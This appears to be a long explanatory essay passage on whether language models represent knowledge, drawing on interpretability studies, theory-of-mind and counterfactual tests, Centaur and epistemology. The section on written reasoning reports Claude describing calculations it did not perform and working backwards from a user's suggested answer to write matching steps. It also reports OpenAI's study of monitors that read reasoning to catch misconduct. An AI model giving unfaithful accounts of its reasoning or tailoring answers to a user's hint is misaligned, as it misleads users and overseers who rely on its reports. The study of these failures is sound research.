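In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar mixture in four open models, including two versions of Llama 3. They studied single units instead of features from an imitation network. For a problem such as 226 − 68, attention first carries the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt. Units in the later layers then raise the scores of possible answers. One unit favours numbers between 150 and 180 when the answer lies in that range. Others respond to simpler patterns, such as whether the first number is even. Each has a small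 effect, but together they make 158 the most probable answer.

In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 200 units per layer were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Of these, 91% matched patterns that the researchers could describe. Switching off all the units for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because other patterns also favoured the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off units for several patterns that applied to the same problem.

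Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of answers. When they examined earlier stages in the training of Pythia-6.9B, they found that its heuristics had developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced another method. So the model does not seem to have switched from stored answers to a rule, as the small clock-arithmetic network did.

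The two studies used different models and tools, which makes their agreement more convincing. Both found that a model combines several partial facts about the answer, such as its size and last digit. These facts are about numbers, not just the wording of the problem, so a bag of heuristics can still contain internal knowledge. But it lacks a single procedure that works for numbers of any length.

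The way numbers are split into tokens may partly explain this. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so it would have to recover the digits before it could add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a separate token for each digit might compute sums differently. The tests also didn't let the models write out intermediate steps, as people often do for longer sums.

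Claude's explanation of its method did not match what the researchers found. When they asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the answer showed the same estimate and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned to do them through a separate process in training. If so, Claude can predict well how a person would explain the sum but can't describe the method it uses.

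### Several mechanisms at once

In the Dallas example, a two-step inference and a shortcut both favoured the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that several computations contributed to the answer for almost every prompt they traced. For instance, when Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, while the name raises the score of basketball.

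Training can leave a model with memorised passages, crude shortcuts and general methods for the same task, and it doesn't necessarily remove the worse ones. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They compare the model's answer to the verdict of an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

A wrong answer to a logic puzzle doesn't prove that a language model has no general method for logic, because other mechanisms may have overridden that method. One example is the argument that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. The argument is valid, on the usual assumption that apples exist, but models accept it less readily than one with believable premises. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies that found internal mechanisms for processing the logical form correctly, along with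 content-sensitive mechanisms that overrode them.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these mechanisms across a whole model. Their method measures how much the loss rises, averaged over many texts, when the weights change slightly. Weights that the model uses for many kinds of text affect this average more than weights that matter only for a few texts. Removing the parts with small effects made the model much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text supplied in the prompt. So at least some of what a model has memorised can be separated from its more general abilities.

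People also use shortcuts alongside careful methods. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They see little sign of such central control in language models. They base this judgement mostly on models from 2025 and earlier, and more on single answers than on long written solutions, in which a model can go back and correct itself.

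This makes it hard to say whether a model as a whole predicts from strings or from knowledge. In the Dallas example, Claude used both to predict the same word. The question is easier to answer for a single task, and sometimes only for a single step in a task.

### Places, dates and who did what to whom

Before circuit tracing, much of the evidence that language models contain knowledge of the world came from probes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama 2 models as they processed the names of places, people and events. The probes could estimate where the places were and when the people lived or the events happened.

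The result attracted attention because it looked like a map inside a language model, but even a record of which names occur together contains a rough map, since nearby towns often appear in the same texts. Recovering coordinates with a probe also doesn't establish that the model uses them. The Dallas experiment is more convincing evidence of use, although it concerns only which state a city is in.

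Later work by Gurnee and others found a representation of position whose function is clearer. Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters it has written on the current line and compares this with the usual line length to predict where the line will break. Tokens don't include their lengths, so the model has to learn them. How models handle facts that change over time is less well understood. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, but it wasn't there in 1900. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year could block the usual link between the bridge and the city, though they knew of no test of this.

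A sentence also describes relations between things. "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" contain the same words but describe different events. *When word order matters*, a brain-imaging study in eLife, compared how people and transformers represent sentences when word meaning and sentence structure vary separately. Thirty people each read 108 sentences in a scanner. The researchers measured how similar the brain activity was for pairs of sentences and how similar the models' vectors were, then checked whether the two sets of similarities matched.

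The transformers matched the brain data better than models that ignored word order, but the match was poor. Models that explicitly encoded the relations between words matched it significantly better. This is evidence against the idea that predicting text leads a model to organise sentences as a brain does.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that the models don't represent who thanked whom, because it depends on the overall similarity of the vectors, and a small part of a vector can hold a fact that the model uses. In Schiffman's experiments, for example, a single direction in the internal activity controlled whether verbs were singular or plural. Researchers would have to swap the roles of the nurse and the pilot inside a model, then ask it who did the thanking, to find out whether it uses those roles.

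### Does written reasoning show the computation?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text without tracing millions of features, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct. In the addition example, Claude gave the right answer but described its method incorrectly.

That explanation came after the answer. Reasoning that comes first can do real work, because the model reads its own earlier tokens when it predicts later ones. A model has a fixed number of layers for each token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it begin the next step with a fresh pass through them. Lindsey and colleagues traced three short examples of this kind of reasoning:

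| Problem | What Claude wrote | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | it used the square root of 64 | it did compute the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | it used a calculator | no sign of any calculation, and it had no calculator |
| The same cosine, to be multiplied by 5, with a user suggesting that the result is 4 | the cosine is 0.8 | it worked backwards from 4 and 5 to get 0.8 |

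To check the last case, the researchers changed the user's suggested answer. Claude's written steps always led to the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, a misleading suggestion made Claude hesitate, but it still computed the right answer. Weakening the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 also made Claude less likely to write 0.8 for the cosine.

The examples are artificial, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. Their method also misses so much that they can't rule out a hidden calculation in the calculator case. But in the third case, the answer clearly came before the written steps that appear to produce it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) extends this approach by tracing selected sentences of a model's reasoning, so that researchers can compare the internal computation with the text.

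A model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. A monitor that reads it may catch a model that writes about cheating on a test, even if the model gives a wrong account of how it did its arithmetic. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers tested how well a monitor could detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct, by reading its reasoning. Reading the reasoning worked better than watching only the model's actions, and longer reasoning usually made detection easier, though leading models were not perfectly transparent.

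Models can also take reasoning steps without writing them down, as Claude did with Dallas and Texas, so a short written solution is weak evidence that the model took only a few steps.

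## Tests of thinking borrowed from psychology

Psychologists can't trace a child's thoughts through individual brain cells, so they infer what children know from what children say and do. Researchers now test language models in the same way, usually with short written stories. Contamination is a particular danger with these tests, because models train on textbooks and papers that describe the best-known ones along with their answers.

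The false-belief test is the most disputed of these. Psychologists use it to measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. To pass, the test-taker has to predict that another person will act on a false belief.

### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In one item from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside, but she reads the label. The model then completes two sentences, each in a separate run. One describes what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn), and the other what she tells a friend she has found (chocolate). GPT-4 gave the right answer in all 1,000 samples of each. The story uses both words equally often, so counting words wouldn't help.

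Kosinski used 40 such tasks. Half were about mislabelled containers, and half were about objects that someone moves while their owner is away. Each task had eight versions. In one, the character has a false belief. In three others, she knows the truth because she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her. The other four repeat these with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 answers right, two per version, which would happen once in 65,536 tries if it picked between the two words at random.

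GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4 would have gotten about 98% of individual answers right and GPT-3.5 about 90%, a smaller gap than the one between their task scores.

A research assistant wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September 2021, so the models can't have memorised those stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) also tested models on newly written false-belief stories. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a Llama 2 model and people were all nearly perfect on them. But new stories with a familiar plot only rule out memorised wording. A model could still have learned that the character in such stories always looks in the wrong place.

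### When Sam can see the popcorn

The first version of Kosinski's paper, from February 2023, had no stories in which the character knows the truth. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, quickly showed why such stories were necessary. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he changed the stories so that the usual answer became wrong, then gave them to GPT-3.5. Some were about Sam's bag. In the others, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

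| Change to the story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam can't read | nothing based on the label | chocolate, 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her what is inside | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket, 97% |
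| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% |

The last case is especially damaging because understanding that Mark knows where he put the cat requires no knowledge of transparent plastic or reading. GPT-3.5's predictions also changed for reasons unrelated to the story. An accidental extra space before one sentence changed its prediction of which snack Sam loves from popcorn to chocolate.

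Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a program gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. This is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general method for working out beliefs. It is weaker evidence that the model couldn't represent beliefs at all, because the model could have failed the altered stories for other reasons, such as not knowing what people can see through.

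People find some of these demands hard too. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find the alterations trivial.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the exact step that goes wrong. They took stories about a transparent container and added one missing inference at a time:

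| What the story makes explicit | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| The character looks at it | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 was familiar with the word "transparent", but it seems to have failed because it didn't infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. When the story stated this, GPT-4 usually got the character's belief right. The sentence that helped most comes close to giving away the answer, but a model that always applied the standard plot would have ignored it.

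Strachan and colleagues found that test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. In one of their stories, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, which counted as wrong. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered perfectly. Llama 2 had outscored people on the original question, but further tests suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know something whether or not the story supported that answer.

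### How newer models do

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested much newer models than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ullman's stories had been online for years, so the researchers wrote new ones based on the same kinds of alteration. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in the stories and the wording. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the correct answer more reliably, rather than having a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds.

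Model size also affects performance. On one measure in *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of how models track beliefs, GPT-5 scored 89 on false-belief stories and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96, while a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights scored 55.

Models have also done well on nested beliefs, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 did better than adults on questions with six levels. This may not be a fair comparison of social reasoning, because six levels strain human memory, while a transformer can look back at every word of the story.

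Models have done worse on more complicated plots. Sclar and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate stories, varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves things, and searched for the ones that were hardest for models. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and a Llama 3.1 model got none. Because of this selection, the percentages don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary stories. Neither model had the reasoning training that helped in de Haan and colleagues' tests.

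Games avoid the problem of familiar plots, because the opponent's moves are new each time. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chose whether to work or shirk. The employer, an algorithm that adapted to the player over 150 rounds, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it also adjusted to opponents that reasoned more or fewer steps ahead, and did better than people.

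A memorised story can't easily explain these results, but higher earnings don't always come from understanding an opponent better. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round, although its predictions were right less than half the time. Across all groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from being less predictable.

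### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

A good score on false-belief stories leaves open how the model got it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, investigated this in a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. They compared three kinds of problem that share a structure:

| Problem | What changes | What the question is about |
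|---|---|---|
| Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away | the owner moves it to Juniper Lane | where Alice would look for it |
| A photographer takes a picture of the truck | the owner moves it | where the photograph shows it |
| A program stores a copy of a list | the program changes the original list | what the copy contains |

In each case, the right answer is the old value. Each problem also has a matching version in which the record is up to date because Alice sees the truck move, the photographer arrives later, or the program stores a second name for the same list instead of a copy.

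The researchers examined attention heads, the separate parts of the attention mechanism in each layer. They copied the output of one head at a time from one version into the other and measured how the answer shifted. Heads around layers 29 to 35 mostly responded to whether the record was out of date. Heads in later layers mostly retrieved the answer. When both the answer and the status of the record changed, the pattern of effects closely matched the sum of the patterns from changing each one separately, with a correlation of 0.98.

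Largely the same heads signalled an out-of-date record in all three kinds of problem. Sahin and colleagues took the change in activity that marks an outdated photograph and added it to the model's activity on stories about beliefs. This moved the model's answers about as much as the change taken from the belief stories themselves. The change taken from computer code had about three-quarters of the effect. But changes taken from stories had less than 40% of the normal effect on code, so the sharing was only partial.

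Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that a model can retrieve a stored fact by attaching the same internal label to the fact and to the later point in the text where it uses that fact. Attention then matches the labels.

These experiments are good evidence of knowledge-based prediction. If a model had learned only which words tend to follow false-belief stories, a signal taken from Python code should not change its answer about Alice.

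It's less clear that this amounts to a theory of mind. In people, one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many psychologists take as a sign of special machinery for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such machinery in Qwen, though they couldn't rule it out. They used only three simple story templates, with two possible answers per story. Still, a general method for handling outdated records is a sensible way to answer a question about Alice. It may also help explain the transparent-container failures, because the method works only if the model first infers what the character has seen.

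### Changing the rules but keeping the logic

Counterfactual tasks apply the idea behind Ullman's alterations more broadly. Researchers change an assumption that normally holds, so the familiar answer becomes wrong but the same method still works. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine. To work this out, a person has to understand carrying and can't rely on memorised sums.

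Martha Lewis and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the method to letter puzzles, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. If "abc" changes to "abd", for example, then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt". The counterfactual versions supply an alphabet with some letters swapped, or one made of symbols such as % and &. People solved these about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse on them.

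Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models had trouble with locating letters in an unfamiliar alphabet rather than with the analogy itself. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and so count positions reliably, solved the puzzles about as well as people. This is a reasonable defence of the model's ability to solve analogies, but it also confirms that GPT-4 depended on the usual alphabet without the ability to run code.

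In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence on familiar material with a simple cipher. The model decodes a message by moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet, whatever the message says. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences, but only 13% of those that were improbable. The researchers later ran similar tests on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and its accuracy ranged from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable.

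The gap is a clear trace of training on text prediction, because a pure decoding procedure would work equally well on probable and improbable messages. But o1 must have decoded almost half of the improbable messages, since nobody guesses an improbable sentence by luck. Stronger models have since gone much further beyond familiar material and have even proved new theorems, so it would be wrong to treat the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a permanent limit.

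A model can solve an unfamiliar puzzle by a method its designer did not intend. Mitchell's group tested o3, Claude and Gemini on puzzles in which a rule changes one grid of coloured squares into another. The researchers gave the models the colours as numbers and asked for both the new grid and the rule. When the models got the grid right, their rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their rules treated the colour codes as quantities, for example by picking the largest number. When the puzzles were pictures, the models sometimes gave the right rule but a grid of the wrong size. Someone who scored only the grids would therefore overestimate the models' reasoning in the number version and underestimate it in the picture version.

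### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of mismatch, between explaining a concept and applying it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completes an ABAB poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

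One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they misjudged whether an example fitted the concept in more than a quarter of cases, compared with half for random guessing. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example.

An exam can test people on a definition because someone who gives a good one can usually apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a test designed for people is valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. This is a serious problem for many published scores, but the models may still have known more about rhyme than its definition, since they often applied their concepts correctly. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the percentages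 probably don't describe today's leading models.

### Everyday physics

*Elements of World Knowledge*, or EWoK, tests language models on simple facts that people rarely need to write down. Suppose a piano is in front of Ali. If Ali turns left, the piano is on Ali's right, and if Ali turns right, it is on Ali's left. A model passes an item if it gives each conclusion a higher probability after the situation that fits it than after the other. Because the test compares the same conclusion in two situations, favoring the more common conclusion does not help a model pass.

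EWoK, a test set from Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2025), contains 4,374 items in 11 domains. They tried it on 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights, and all of them did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. We would expect this pattern from systems that learn from text, since people write much more about helping and deceiving each other than about whether a piano is to someone's left or right. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of what training on text teaches most easily than of what current models can't do.

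A study of pulleys shows how well a heuristic can work on a physical problem. Mechanical advantage measures how much a pulley system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. A mechanical advantage of 2 halves the force. Systems with the same number of pulleys can have different mechanical advantages, because some pulleys only change the rope's direction.

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave models the code for pulley diagrams, but not the pictures, and asked them to estimate mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. The best model, GPT-4o, was right only 26% of the time, but its average estimates rose with the true values. The models mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling. Their estimates depended mainly on the number of pulleys, which is a useful clue but not the right method.

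The researchers then asked the models to choose between a working system and one with the same parts scattered at random. The models chose the working system 81% of the time, but they usually explained their choices as if both systems worked. In the final experiment, the faulty system was properly connected but arranged so that pulling the rope moved nothing. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 51%, no better than chance.

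So the models had some knowledge of which features matter and could recognise an obvious jumble, but they couldn't follow the force along the rope. Like the taxi models, they had some of the pieces but lacked the connections between them. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024. Robertson and Wolff have kept the diagrams private so that future models can't train on them and the test can be repeated fairly.

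### Centaur

Centaur, a language model trained specifically to predict what people do in psychology experiments, is the clearest case of predicting behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They collected written transcripts of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how much it pays. The transcript contains the instructions, the choices and the payouts.

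They then gave further training to a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, counting the loss only on the tokens that recorded people's choices. They tested it on participants whose data it hadn't seen:

| Model | Average loss per choice | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' models for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
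| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also worked when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a task with two. Llama almost matched the psychologists' models even before the extra training, so it had already learned a lot about how people choose from ordinary text.

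Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it models how people think. In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur repeated up to 256. They could also get it to give a reaction time of one millisecond, which no human can achieve. It had learned what people choose in the experiments it trained on, but not the limits of memory and speed that shape those choices. Similarly, the transformer trained on orbits learned their shapes but not gravity.

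Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. When they removed the instructions from four tasks, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted what the participants had really chosen. The first result is the stronger objection, because it suggests that much of Centaur's success comes from continuing patterns in a person's past choices. The second is weaker because the transcripts still contained earlier choices, which showed that the participants weren't following that order, so a good predictor should have ignored it. Centaur did generally predict best with the full text, so the instructions made some difference.

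Binz and colleagues offer a partial answer by having Centaur go through whole experiments on its own, with no human choices to continue. In a slot-machine task, it scored about as well as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another game, it predicted people's choices 64% of the time but those of artificial players only 35%, so it had learned something specific to people. Binz and colleagues also see Centaur partly as a tool for finding theories. Where it predicts choices that a simple psychological model misses, there is a pattern left to explain. They used this method to improve a model of how people weigh expert ratings.

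That is a good defence of Centaur's usefulness, but if the simpler model provides the explanation, much of the critics' point is correct. Centaur shows that a system can predict behaviour very well without producing it the way people do. Prediction may still need internal knowledge, because Centaur started from a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, and representing people's habits is a kind of knowledge.

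### Mistakes that people make too

*Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) challenges critics who often treat a model's sensitivity to irrelevant content as proof that it isn't really reasoning. One of the paper's tests is the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the task is to decide which cards need to be turned over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

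The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often choosing D and 3. They do much better on a logically identical problem in which the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and they choose whom to check from a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 30-year-old and a 16-year-old. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and that both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the logic agreed with common beliefs.

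If this kind of mistake proved that models can't reason, it would prove the same about people. But models also fail at tasks that people usually get right. People rarely think that Mark has forgotten where he put the cat, and they coped well with Lewis and Mitchell's unfamiliar alphabets. Even when models and people make similar mistakes, the causes may differ. A model trained on human writing could reproduce people's biased conclusions without having whatever causes the bias in people, just as Centaur can predict choices without human limits on memory.

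### Designing better tests

Mitchell draws on research with babies and animals, who, like AI models, can't explain their thinking. Her 2026 article in *AI Magazine*, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*, grew out of a 2025 lecture at a large AI conference. In the lecture, she asked researchers to be suspicious of their tendency to see human qualities in machines, to test other explanations of a success, to vary the questions, to investigate how a system gets its answers, to separate competence from performance, and to study mistakes and publish negative results.

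Her main example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 found no trick, and the horse could perform without its trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then discovered that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face. It had been watching for tiny changes of expression that showed when to stop. More arithmetic questions, however hard, would never have revealed this, so a harder benchmark isn't necessarily better.

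Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about Kosinski's work in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They welcome his extra stories but want researchers to rule out more of the simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as animal researchers do. False-belief research has since moved in this direction, with Pi and colleagues' one-sentence changes and Sahin and colleagues' experiments on attention heads.

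Testing claims about thinking takes time. In 2007, a well-known study reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Another group objected in 2012 that the babies may have just liked seeing the climbing puppet bounce at the top, and in 2024 a repeat of the study in 37 laboratories found no preference. Babies did not change during those 17 years, but new language models appear quickly. Ullman compares testing them to filling a basin with holes in it, because by the time researchers have shown that one model lacks an ability, someone is claiming that the next model has it.

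## Whether a language model knows what it says

An old-fashioned thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room cools. The strip's shape carries information about the temperature and switches on the heating. It can also be wrong, as when the thermostat hangs in a draught. These features are enough for the strip to represent the temperature, but few people would say the thermostat knows the room is cold. So even good evidence that a language model represents Texas or an Othello board doesn't settle whether it knows anything about them.

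### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, which goes back to Plato, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have a good reason to believe it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that this isn't enough. Suppose someone looks at a clock that reads three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief is true, and it is reasonable to trust a clock, but they are right only by luck. Philosophers have suggested many changes to this account, such as requiring a reliable method or that the person would have believed something else if the facts had been different, but they haven't agreed on one.

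When a chatbot says that the capital of Texas is Austin, the answer is true, but it is harder to establish that the chatbot believes it or has justification for it. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, points out that a model has no direct causal contact with the facts and no clearly available reasons for its claims. He also thinks believing something means committing to it despite uncertainty, and he sees neither commitment nor hesitation in a language model.

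Theories of knowledge were designed for people, so they assume that the knower is an agent. For language models, Broersen prefers a pragmatic sense of "knowledge", in which a model has knowledge much as a text contains it. He adds that if the facts had been different, the model's answers would have been different too. If Texas had made Houston its capital, the training text would name Houston, and so would the model. This is an advantage over the stopped clock, which would show three o'clock at any time of day. But an encyclopaedia's contents would also have been different, so this sense of "knowledge" doesn't distinguish a system that knows things from one that people can learn things from.

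### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul drew a different distinction, which has shaped much of the later debate. They describe ordinary human knowledge as worldly. Someone has worldly knowledge of a fact if they grasp it by using a world model, which Yildirim and Paul say must capture causal structure. For example, people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they have a model of how objects move when forces act on them.

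Instrumental knowledge is knowledge that a system has because of what it can do. A language model has it if it gives answers that are relevant and mostly true across a wide enough range of tasks. Yildirim and Paul suggest that models manage this by working out the task from the text. "TL;DR", for instance, signals that a summary comes next. The model then predicts

P(next token | text so far, inferred task)

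Knowing what one says goes beyond knowing a language. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. They found language models surprisingly good at formal competence. Yildirim and Paul reply that GPT-4 gave convincing answers to some of the examples supposed to require functional competence. They doubt that post-training can explain all of this success, because base models can sometimes do as well when given a few examples in the prompt.

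Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 two versions of the balancing question, ten times each:

| Question | GPT-4's usual answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Is it easier to balance a ball on a box, or a box on a ball? | a ball on a box | 10 out of 10 |
| Is it easier to balance a sphere on a cube, or a cube on a sphere? | a cube on a sphere | 8 out of 10 |

The two questions describe the same physical situation, so a model that imagined the objects, even roughly, should have answered them the same way. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, a method that works for common wording but gets less reliable as the wording gets rarer. Two questions put to one model from 2023 aren't enough to establish how it answered either of them, but they illustrate what instrumental knowledge without worldly knowledge would look like.

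They admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that predicting text produces world models. They considered the leap realistic in a small domain because of OthelloGPT, but its tokens correspond to squares on the board, and ordinary writing has no tokens that correspond in this way to forces or positions. They had weaker evidence for large models trained on ordinary language. One study found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how similar colours look to people and how similar a model's vectors for those colours are, although colour is a simple domain that people often write about.

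They therefore expect a trade-off, because a detailed world model takes a lot of computation and a coarse one is good enough for most text. Predicting whether spilled water will run left or right, for example, takes much less physics than predicting its exact path. Training should produce only the knowledge of the world that helps enough with common tasks to justify the computation. This fits the patchy results on taxi routes and pulleys.

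### Knowing a fact without a model of its subject

If instrumental knowledge is knowledge, then a system can know things without a world model. This is clearly right for some facts. A quiz contestant who remembers from a reliable book that tungsten melts at about 3,420 °C can know this without any idea of what holds a metal together. Much of what people know about history and geography is like this. A language model that reliably gives the same figure for tungsten seems to be in a similar position to the contestant, at least as far as world models are concerned.

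The balancing example is different because knowing this kind of fact normally involves being able to work it out again when the objects have other names or sizes, which takes some model of balance, however crude. If someone said that a ball on a box is easier to balance than a box on a ball, and a minute later that a cube on a sphere is easier than a sphere on a cube, we would doubt that they had known the first answer, since they might only have heard it somewhere. So whether knowing a fact requires a world model depends on the fact. The more a question requires an answer that nobody has recorded, the less plausible it is that a system could reliably know the answer without such a model.

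Defining knowledge by success also has the awkward consequence that Block's conversation machine, which only looks up replies, has more instrumental knowledge than any language model. The machine succeeds on every task that anyone can put to it in an hour. Yildirim and Paul could exclude it by requiring that a system infer the structure of the task, but they suggest such inference only as a possible explanation of how language models succeed. If they made it a condition, instrumental knowledge would depend partly on what happens inside the system, and answers alone would no longer be enough to establish it.

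### Maps, abacuses and agents

In *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul, the philosophers and cognitive scientists Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. Their main premises are that language models are tools and not agents, and that no amount of prediction can yield a grasp of causes.

They illustrate the first premise with a map, which doesn't know the way home, and an abacus, which isn't clever at arithmetic. People use these things to navigate and calculate, so the knowledge belongs to the people. Likewise, a language model performs our tasks and has none of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards. They add that a model of something doesn't become the thing it models.

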